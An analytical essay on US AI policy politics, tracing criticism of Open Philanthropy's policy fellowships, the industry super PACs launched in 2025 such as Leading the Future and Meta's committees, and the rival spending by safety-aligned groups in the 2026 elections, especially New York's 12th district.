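The accusation with the widest appeal was that Open Philanthropy wanted rules that would protect the companies it was close to. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Moskovitz was a major investor when Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on laws that affected their funder.

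Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, responded in Politico's October article that licensing the most advanced models would impose costs mainly on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He said start-ups building less dangerous systems would be exempt and would gain an advantage. Venkatasubramanian and other experts thought limits on who could do "risky" AI work would instead entrench the leading companies.

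Both could be right about different start-ups. A start-up that never intends to build a model above the licensing threshold benefits if its larger rivals have to pay for compliance, but one that hopes to compete with OpenAI would have to pay too, from a much smaller budget. The effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold and how much of the cost is fixed, but the articles' critics and defenders mostly argued about licensing in general.

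The financial ties were real, but they are weak evidence of a plan to profit. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, but he and Tuna had by then given away several times that amount through Open Philanthropy, so it would have been strange for them to fund policy fellowships to enrich themselves. It is easier to imagine a subtler bias, in which people who invest in a company, sit on its trust or have friends there may find its view of good regulation more convincing than outsiders would.

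Former employees of AI companies are sometimes their harshest critics, as Zwetsloot fairly pointed out about Blumenthal's fellow and others like him. Zwetsloot had himself been a contractor at OpenAI for a few months. But a congressional office can't easily tell in advance whether a former employee will be critical of the industry.

### From news story to congressional letters

Conservative outlets soon ran their own versions of the story. The Daily Caller News Foundation described Open Philanthropy as a "left-wing billionaire-backed philanthropic organization". In March 2024 the New York Post reported that EA was "secretly placing followers" at the heart of the White House.

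The first formal response in Congress was more limited. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. They were worried about how the institute would award research grants and about the quality of some AI safety research. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented the letter as being about RAND, which overstates its connection to RAND.

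Two months after the letter, three of its signers asked Congress to give the institute another $10 million, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). The request had bipartisan support. The letter therefore did not mark a turn against the institute. These members seem to have wanted a larger institute with a better process for choosing grantees, and AI safety advocates should probably have wanted the same.

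Cruz was much more hostile. In July 2024 he wrote to four agencies to ask for the names of staff who worked on AI while outside organisations paid them. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported the inquiry on 9 July. The letter to the National Science Foundation from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) says that critics have "reasonable concerns" about fellows serving their funders, and cites only Bordelon's first article for those concerns.

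Cruz focused on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to the government and keep paying them. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office. Cruz noted that the White House claimed to have completed more than 100 actions under the AI order after hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and he suspected that borrowed staff had done the rest of the work.

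The accusation grew as articles, letters and press releases repeated it. Bordelon had written about a foundation with ties to AI companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* described the foundation's fellows as staff "funded by Big Tech companies". In September, Cruz's letter to RAND called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which it has never been. It also described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's trust, though VentureBeat had reported that he left at the end of 2023.

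Buchanan's arrangement under this law could look worse than it was. Georgetown kept him on its payroll when Matheny brought him to the White House. But documents the Washington Examiner later obtained show that the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET did not pay for his White House work. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also said the Trump administration had used the same law to hire AI experts.

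Cruz would very likely have fought the executive order without the grants, even if RAND had never seen a draft, because he thought it would discourage innovation and protect established companies. His July letter to the National Science Foundation is mainly about staffing, but in it he treats borrowed staff as a means of carrying out the order. The articles gave him more people to blame, and without them he would have had less reason to ask agencies about borrowed staff or to demand documents from RAND. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Republicans had many reasons for wanting that besides the articles.

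### The programmes after the articles

The fellowship grew after the publicity. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from early 2026, Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35 that year, its largest cohort so far. If the first cohort had 15 fellows, the next three averaged a little over 20. By comparison, TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists only in Congress, announced 15 fellows in 2026 in *Where They're Serving*.

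| Horizon fellowship | Early years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows in the cohort | 15 (2022) | 35 |
| Base salary | $70,000 or $105,000 for most (2023) | $78,000 to over $190,000 (for 2027 placements) |
| Most senior level | fellow | senior fellow, typically with 12 or more years' experience |

The salary range comes from a notice Rutgers University posted for applicants. The senior level is new, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) says that these fellows will typically lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. Adding this level suggests that Horizon was not trying to look less influential after 2023.

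Horizon also has more protection from partisan attack than the 2023 coverage might suggest. By autumn 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had hosted fellows too. Republican offices evidently valued the free expertise more than they worried about the association with EA. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it.

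Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder also grew, directing over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, says the funder is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. These totals include global health and animal welfare, so they don't measure growth in its AI policy spending.

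Horizon might have grown even faster without the controversy over the articles, because demand for people who understand AI rose enormously in these years. Some offices may have declined fellows because of the controversy, and some good candidates may not have applied, but the number of placements would not show either. Still, the fellowship more than doubled from its first cohort, so any such effect was too small to stop it from expanding.

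Open Philanthropy made changes that look like responses to its critics, though it usually gave other reasons. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He would no longer gain personally if Anthropic prospered, but the charity would. The foundation said it changed its name because it had a growing number of donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the EA label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", but confirmed that the foundation still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

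Coefficient Giving has also become more willing to deal openly with government. In July 2026 it announced its first managing director of public policy, Caleb Watney, who oversees its US AI policy work and its government relations (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney previously helped run the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to speed up scientific and industrial progress. That background may make it harder for opponents to portray the foundation as hostile to technology.

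### Visibility and concealment

Calling these programmes secret was largely unfair. Open Philanthropy had put its name on the first fellowship, listed the fellows and their hosts, and published much of the evidence that its opponents used against it. Horizon's website also listed fellows, and Cruz's letter to RAND cites that list along with Open Philanthropy's grant pages.

But readers had to look for this information. When the fellowship became Horizon's, its title no longer included the funder's name. A lobbyist or citizen meeting a Senate aide would not necessarily learn who paid the aide's salary, and no central register listed the people on loan to agencies. Horizon's largest listed grant for 2022, $6.5 million, came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose donor-advised funds let people give without appearing in the recipient's public records. Most of its listed money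 for 2024 came through similar funds. Donors can have ordinary administrative reasons to give this way, but it made Horizon's funding harder to trace just after critics had complained about hidden money.

The appearance of concealment made the stories more attractive to write. Lazzaro's "covertly" and the New York Post's "secretly" would have made little sense if the fellows' hosts had routinely announced who was paying. RAND is an even clearer example, because Politico would have had much less to reveal in December if RAND had said publicly in October 2023 that it was helping with the order. However, the White House might not have wanted the help if it had to be disclosed.

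More openness probably would not have prevented the criticism. The registered lobbyists disclosed what the law required and still got a hostile headline, and Protect Our Future was criticized even though its advertisements in Oregon were conspicuous. The timing also suggests that a lack of disclosure was not the main cause. The fellowship operated for well over a year with its funder's grants on public record, but it drew many critics only once Congress and the White House were preparing rules for AI. The movement got still more attention in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which included people with EA ties, briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

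Most likely, the prospect of regulation made people care who was advising the government, and they then discovered a billionaire's money where they hadn't expected it. A donor could easily have reduced the surprise, for example by asking hosts to name the funder wherever they listed a fellow. Objections to the money itself would have been much harder to avoid, because Open Philanthropy's critics on the left and the right disagreed about almost everything else it was alleged to have done.

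## The AI industry's political groups formed in 2025

In August 2025 AI investors and executives launched a network of political committees called Leading the Future, a far more expensive form of opposition than Bordelon's articles or Cruz's letters. Meta announced its own committee the same week and another in September. Leading the Future's leaders called it a "counterforce" to people who wanted to slow AI down. No other opponents described so far blamed the advocates this openly, but most of the other evidence suggests that the advocates were not the main cause.

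### Leading the Future's donors and structure

The network's first backers were the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. They had already committed more than $100 million, according to the launch announcement, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (Georgia CEO, 2025). The network promised to support candidates of either party who favoured rapid AI development and to oppose those who would restrict or delay it. It started work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

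Its main policy aim was federal preemption of state AI laws. Leading the Future calls this a "national regulatory framework", which the news outlet NOTUS describes as an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own laws. How much regulation remained would depend on what Congress put in their place. In 2025 the network's leaders mostly argued for light rules and against a "patchwork" of state ones. By May 2026 they were telling Axios that the framework should also protect "the safety of kids, users and communities".

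Two political consultants run the network. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a Republican digital-campaign firm, and Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. They also have a super PAC for each party. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, reports that the Republican one, American Mission, registered in August 2025 and the Democratic one, Think Big, in October. Separate committees presumably make it easier for a candidate to accept help from a network that is also helping the other party.

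The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. Nathan Leamer, a former Targeted Victory executive, leads it. Before the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. According to NOTUS, such a group can praise or criticise a candidate by name without revealing who paid, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

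OpenAI's role is disputed. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up the network. In May 2026 Leamer told a reporter that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) denies that the company has given to any super PAC and describes the Brockmans' support as personal. Leamer may have been counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's. Public records can't settle the question because Build American AI doesn't disclose its donors.

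Transformer, which has done much of the reporting on the network, has its own ties to safety philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, has funded its publisher. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* records that Leamer raised a similar objection when asked for comment, naming Open Philanthropy among the outlet's funders. Transformer's figures from public filings are easy to check, but its descriptions of motives need more caution.

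### Pledges and receipts

Early in 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. NOTUS reports that the super PAC's own FEC filing showed $50.3 million. Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, almost all of that total. Think Big and American Mission received $5 million each from Leading the Future and $750,000 between them from other donors. Excluding the transfers from Leading the Future, public filings account for about $51 million of the $125 million.

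Some of the other $74 million probably went to Build American AI. The network said it had $70 million in cash at the end of the year, but its three super PACs together reported about $50 million, so about $20 million must have been elsewhere.

Much of the rest may have been promised but not yet paid. Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Telecom Live's *Rise of AI lobby in Silicon Valley* gives the same total for Andreessen Horowitz. If the network counted both donors' 2026 payments as money already raised, that would add $50 million and explain most of the gap. This is only a guess based on the totals.

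Andreessen and Horowitz later gave another $25 million between them. The Brockmans gave only half of what they had pledged at the launch. In June 2026 Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff, some of whom had criticised the first gift, that the couple had no plans to give more.

### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million and won almost all the races they entered, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. They helped friendly candidates in both parties and attacked unfriendly ones. One advertisement called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" without mentioning cryptocurrency. An employee of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company and major donor, said the aim was to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive",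 meaning their chances of re-election.

In two prominent races, Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). Porter lost, but she was in a difficult race anyway. A super PAC can also raise its success rate by backing favourites, so Fairshake's record is weaker evidence of its power over voters than politicians may have assumed.

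The method can work with little influence over voters, because most legislators have no strong views on cryptocurrency or AI and would rather not have millions of dollars spent against them. If a $10 million campaign against one legislator persuaded fifty others to leave a bill alone, it would have cost $200,000 per legislator persuaded. The threat works only if legislators hear about it and believe the money is there, so a network has good reason to announce the largest total it can defend.

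Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state AI safety bill. Think Big spent $118,350 against him in its first week of advertising, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Later advertisements accused Bores of helping immigration authorities deport people through his work at the data-analysis company Palantir, which Lonsdale, one of the network's own donors, had co-founded. Bores told Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, that the network's main reason for declaring its campaign against him so early was "to try to scare anyone else from taking action".

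New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, rewrote the RAISE Act before signing it in December 2025, bringing it close to a law California had already passed. Other industry lobbyists were also pressing her office, including a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, so the advertisements may have made little difference. Leading the Future endorsed the act in 2026, although it had spent millions against the act's sponsor, Bores. The group had reason to do both, since the final act was weaker than the bill Bores had proposed, and punishing him would still discourage legislators in other states.

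People as well as methods carried over from cryptocurrency politics. Vlasto had been Fairshake's spokesman since 2023, and Lehane had directed much of Coinbase's political work and helped set Fairshake up. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) describes how Conway, who had given Fairshake $500,000, broke with it in 2024 over its $12 million of advertising for Brown's Republican opponent. His return a year later as a donor to Leading the Future suggests that he objected more to Fairshake's choice of target than to its method. By October 2026, he reportedly regretted giving to Leading the Future as well (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

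### Meta's two committees

Meta organised separately and concentrated on state elections. Its first committee was Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California). The committee's principal officers are Greg Maurer and Brian Rice, both Meta vice presidents for public policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta launches super PAC focused on AI-friendly candidates*. The second committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, works across several states. It launched on 23 September, according to *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation* (Bowden, 2025). The Republican strategist Brian Baker runs it with a Democratic consulting firm. Quartz reports that Mark Zuckerberg hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve his relations with Republicans.

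Meta describes both committees as Section 527 organisations, a tax category for political groups. They support candidates for state office and report to the Internal Revenue Service. Their money is easier to trace than Leading the Future's because it comes from one company. Meta promised each committee tens of millions of dollars. It transferred $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project in late September 2025, according to tax filings cited by TechStory. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) reports that Meta had put $65 million into the two committees by February 2026, which implies that about $20 million went to the California committee.

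| Group | Announced | On record by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its two party super PACs | over $100m at launch, then $125m raised in 2025 (both including nonprofits) | about $51m |
| Build American AI | at least $10m of advertising | donors and receipts not public |
| American Technology Excellence Project | tens of millions | $45m |
| META California | tens of millions | about $20m |

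The press reported in 2025 that the new groups had commitments of up to $200 million. The documented total is about $116 million. More than half of that came from Meta, although Leading the Future got most of the attention.

When Meta started its California committee, a spokesperson told Fox Business that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation" (*Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*). To explain the national committee, Meta cited more than 1,100 technology bills in state legislatures that year, according to Barchart. One of the committee's three priorities is to give parents control over how their children use AI and the internet. This reflects an older argument over social media, in which Meta wants app stores to be responsible for checking users' ages.

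### Did the safety advocates provoke it?

The strongest evidence that the groups were part of the backlash is what Moffatt and Vlasto told The Wall Street Journal when their network launched. They described "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", and said their network was "going to be the counterforce". The Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025) reported that the network's backers wanted to quash the debate over whether AI might overpower humanity. When Build American AI started, the two men promised to challenge misinformation from "ideological groups".

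Some of this hostility was probably sincere. Andreessen Horowitz and the safety movement had been arguing for years, and the industry could draw on the articles about Open Philanthropy to describe its opponents as a rich and secretive network. But consultants raising money also have an obvious reason to exaggerate the threat. Even in their statement, Moffatt and Vlasto objected to the regulation this force might produce as well as to the force itself.

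Donors had other motives too. Gizmodo, summarising an interview with Wired, reports that Brockman wanted to encourage government support for AI while the technology was getting bad press. AI gets bad press for many reasons, including job losses and harm to children, that would worry people even without philanthropists' involvement. President Trump's friendliness to technology and cryptocurrency also encouraged Silicon Valley donors, so part of the spending looks like an attempt to take advantage of a favourable political climate in Washington.

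The claim that advocates had bought public opinion became more prominent after the network's launch. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed "propaganda money" for Americans' low opinion of AI, according to Fortune (2025). The claim helps explain how the industry and its allies later justified their campaign, but it is poor evidence of why donors had funded it months earlier.

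### The dates of the policy fights

Andreessen Horowitz was organising politically well before August 2025. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and treated it as a top political issue. Their firm then led a campaign against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Conway and OpenAI also opposed. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

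Fairshake's victories in November 2024 showed donors what election spending could do. Transformer, summarising The Wall Street Journal's reporting, says Lehane was involved in early conversations about a similar effort for AI in 2025. It dates them only to "earlier in the year", so they may have begun before Congress rejected the industry's main request.

The House included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in its version of the 2025 budget bill. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported the moratorium. In July the Senate voted to remove it, after opposition from both parties. Leading the Future was formed less than two months later with the same aim and a plan to elect a Congress more willing to support it.

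The vote mattered to the industry because it left state legislatures free to act. California was close to passing SB 53, which requires certain AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act. Three of the network's first four states were among those where AI companies fought over safety bills in 2025 or 2026. Donors put most of their disclosed money into committees that influence who writes the laws. This suggests that their main aim was not to punish safety philanthropists, since they could have concentrated on exposing those philanthropists' grants instead.

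In seeking the moratorium, the industry also asked Congress to take away powers that states already had, which went beyond defending itself against a new rule. It spent more on elections after Congress refused. Whatever safety groups contributed to the Senate vote, senators from both parties had their own reasons to protect their states' laws, so the industry would probably have had to fight for preemption anyway.

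### Comparing the advocates' budget

AI safety donors had spent comparable sums in Washington before August 2025, but over a longer period and for other purposes. The grants to CSET, RAND and Horizon described earlier totalled about $125 million between 2019 and 2023, the same amount that Leading the Future announced for half a year. Most of the grant money went to CSET for research, much of which had little to do with regulating AI companies. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article about effective altruists in the capital, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on influential organisations in the hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that also combines research and advocacy.

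*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from the Bull Moose Project, which is hostile to the movement, later gave a larger figure of over $611 million for "political giving" by effective-altruist megadonors and people connected to Anthropic. That total includes money for Democratic candidates and other causes, so it can't be used to estimate what anyone spent pushing for AI regulation. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's use of the figure deceptive.

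The advocates had much less experience with election spending on AI. Protect Our Future had focused on pandemics and lost its donor in 2022. Safety advocates started their own super PAC network, Public First, after Leading the Future had announced its plans, and Transformer described it as retaliation. The industry's donors were therefore not responding to an existing AI safety super PAC.

The sums also look small compared with what the companies had at stake. Meta says it is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, so a rule that reduced the value of that investment by a tenth of one per cent would cost it $100 million for every $100 billion invested. A few bills with a serious chance of passing are enough to give a company in that position a reason to spend on politics, even if no rival lobby has an equal budget.

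### How much would have formed anyway

Fairshake is the best comparison, because cryptocurrency companies raised and spent about $135 million through it without any catastrophic-risk philanthropists campaigning against them. Sam Bankman-Fried, the best-known effective-altruist donor, had even funded a cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake shared a leading donor, a spokesman and a strategist with Leading the Future. It also spent more in one election than the AI network's super PACs reported receiving in their first six months. An industry can therefore build this kind of operation in response to regulators and unfriendly senators alone.

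The comparison with cryptocurrency is imperfect. Coinbase's chief operating officer told Lapowsky that cryptocurrency had been "on the brink of extinction" in the United States, whereas AI companies in 2025 faced mostly proposed laws. Philanthropists had also helped create that milder threat. For example, Encode, a small AI safety nonprofit that has received money from the Future of Life Institute, supported SB 53. Without such groups, there might have been fewer bills aimed at the most advanced models, and those bills mattered most to OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz.

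Meta's spending had much less to do with AI safety groups. They could have been behind only a few of the 1,100 bills Meta complained about, many of which must have concerned privacy, children or social media. Meta would very likely have funded state candidates even if nobody had proposed a law about catastrophic risk.

The contest model gives a rough idea of how opposition might change if only part of the pressure for regulation disappeared. Suppose the total pressure for AI laws is equivalent to $20 million of advocacy, safety donors supply half of it, and the industry has $1 billion at stake. The industry's best response is to spend about $121 million. If the safety donors' half disappeared, its best response would be to spend $90 million, about a quarter less. These inputs are invented, but for small advocacy budgets the percentage drop changes little with the industry's stake.

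The true effect could be larger or smaller, depending on how hard it was for the industry to start organising. If it had been hard, removing half of the pressure might have kept the industry from organising at all. But Fairshake had made it unusually easy by supplying trained staff, willing donors and a method that politicians already feared, so half of the pressure might well have been enough. Several committees appeared suddenly between August and October 2025, so the industry does seem to have reached a threshold, but the failed moratorium probably contributed more to this than any increase in philanthropic spending.

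A reasonable guess is that about three-quarters of the documented $116 million would have appeared without safety philanthropy. This estimate includes nearly all of Meta's $65 million and a little over half of Leading the Future's $51 million. The true share could easily be 60% or 90%. Most of the remainder was probably a response to bills that philanthropists had helped to advance. Quieter advocacy for the same bills would have prevented little of that response, although it would have given Moffatt and Vlasto a less imposing opponent to cite when raising money.

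Fairshake's example may also have led those donors to expect too much. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories in the 2026 elections. Few voters had strong opinions about cryptocurrency in 2024, but by 2026 a great many had opinions about AI.

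## AI spending and counter-spending in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future wanted legislators to fear the consequences of regulating AI, but it also gave supporters of regulation a reason to raise money. Safety advocates and some new allies mobilized against the industry, which had done much to provoke them. By early November 2026, committees that favoured regulation had spent $44.4 million on the federal elections, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side, according to *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute (Gage, 2026).

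### Who paid for the response

Public First is the largest of the new groups. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it a few months after Leading the Future launched. It has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC is bipartisan.

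Anthropic had given the nonprofit $40 million by the election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of its money on elections. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for policy work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

Most of those other donors are unknown. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that the nonprofit had more than $50 million on hand in the spring, when its only disclosed gift was $20 million from Anthropic. At least $30 million must have come from donors it had not named. The super PACs must name their donors, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic and Adobe, who gave up to $100,000 each. But the three super PACs together held only about $2.8 million at the end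 of March, and by late June Public First had spent about $15 million on a single race. Much of that probably came through the nonprofit. Critics who in 2023 had accused safety donors of hiding their influence had a better case here than against the Horizon fellowships.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together focus on attacking candidates. Guardrails had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and nonprofit by mid-October (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending that month. Its leaders are Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage calls both groups "AI populists" because they worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself.

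| Group | Known sources of money | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Anthropic ($40m, not for elections); other donors unnamed | corporate and undisclosed |
| Public First's super PACs | Dario Amodei ($1m); Anthropic and Adobe employees | individual, and probably undisclosed |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees; the American Federation of Teachers; the American Association of University Professors | individual and union |
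| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | individual |
| Dream NYC | employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street | individual |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple | individual |

US tax law bars charitable foundations from funding election campaigns, so catastrophic-risk philanthropists can openly join this contest only by giving their own money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective-altruism community, is one such donor. He told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future raise money and support candidates, because he did not want AI companies to gain the influence over candidates that cryptocurrency companies had in 2024. His account is direct testimony that the industry's campaign prompted donations to its opponents, although donors like to present their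 giving as defensive.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, says in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. If so, a company did more than philanthropists to prompt it. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". That rivalry probably explains some of Anthropic's giving, but it can't explain why teachers' unions or Eliosoff joined in.

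### New York's 12th district

The two sides fought hardest over a Manhattan seat that Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up. The winner of the June Democratic primary was almost certain to win the seat. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, ran against Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator and Nadler's preferred successor. Their best-known rivals were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of President Trump.

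According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, or roughly $1.85 in support for each dollar of opposition. The ratio is about $2.40 using Rogelberg's figure of $19 million in support, which includes other pro-safety groups, and about $1.60 using Sledge's combined total of $21.3 million for the two networks.

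Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, about four points behind when news outlets called the race, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

These figures overstate Bores's financial advantage. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support Lasher, which brought the outside money on Lasher's side to about $18 million, roughly the same as on Bores's side. Lasher was also the favourite before most of the AI money arrived. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that prediction markets had Lasher well ahead in early March, when the AI groups had spent only $2.55 million on the race.

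### Whether the attack helped Bores

On the eve of the primary, Piper argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) that Bores had gained support since the attack began. The public polls offer only limited support for this claim. Piper also thought the cryptocurrency industry's method would fail for AI because voters were starting to care intensely about the technology.

| | Bores | Lasher | Undecided | Bores's share of decided voters |
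|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Policy Polling, late February | 20% | 19% | 30% | 29% |
| Hart Research Associates, mid-March | 19% | 14% | 28% | 26% |
| Emerson College Polling, May | 20% | 22% | 32% | 29% |
| Result, 23 June | about 35% | 39% | – | about 35% |

Bores's support barely changed between February and May. It rose at the end, when undecided voters had to choose and Schlossberg and Conway faded, but Lasher's rose more. All of these polls came after the attack began, so they don't show where Bores started. The February figures match those that Public First gave to Transformer, so Public First probably commissioned that poll. Leading the Future's own poll and a poll for Conway's campaign both put Bores at 11%.

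The February and March polls are the best evidence of the attack's effect, because Leading the Future was then outspending Public First by about three to one. Voters liked Bores about as much as Lasher but were considerably more likely to dislike him, which is what one would expect if the attack advertisements worked as intended. In Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), 25% of voters had a favourable opinion of each candidate, but 19% had an unfavourable opinion of Bores and 9% of Lasher. In Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), 37% were positive about each candidate, but 17% were negative about Bores and 6% about Lasher.

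Younger voters seem to have been much less receptive to the attack than older ones. In Public Policy Polling's survey, 58% of voters aged 45 or under said they had recently heard mostly negative things about Bores, as did 58% of those over 65. But the younger group viewed him favourably by 40% to 10%, while the older group viewed him unfavourably by 26% to 15%. These subgroups are small, and younger voters may have liked Bores before they saw any advertising. A later poll for AARP, an organisation for older Americans, had Lasher ahead by 32% to 21% among voters aged 50 and over.

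One result in the Hart survey fits Piper's account better. Among voters who knew all four main candidates, Bores led Lasher by 38% to 24%. Publicity about the attack could have helped Bores, a little-known legislator, by making more people aware of him. But voters who can identify four candidates three months before a primary follow politics closely, and they might have preferred Bores anyway.

Without a baseline, I can only guess from the polls, but most likely the advertisements hurt Bores while the attention and money they attracted helped him. Public First would surely have spent much less on Bores if Leading the Future had ignored him.

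The attack made AI politics more visible. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also concluded that the industry had made AI a more visible issue for voters. News coverage of the spending probably raised the issue's visibility more than the advertisements did. In the Illinois primaries in March, where AI and cryptocurrency groups often lost, their advertisements "only occasionally alluded to their industries", according to Fortune (2026).

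AI was still far from being voters' main concern. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but ranked 29th out of 39.

### What the defence of Bores cost

Bores's rivals attacked him over Public First's support. Lasher and Schlossberg both criticised him in a televised debate over help from super PACs linked to Anthropic, according to Hell Gate's *Talk Congress to Me*. On election night Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". A similar complaint arose earlier in North Carolina, where Jobs and Democracy spent about $1.6 million to support Representative Valerie Foushee. The Nation (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing Foushee's challenger, Nida Allam, who had promised to take on the AI lobby.

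The larger cost was the money: Public First used about a third of the safety side's federal election spending to help one supporter of AI regulation against another. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin report. Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had targeted, but Lasher wanted much the same rules.

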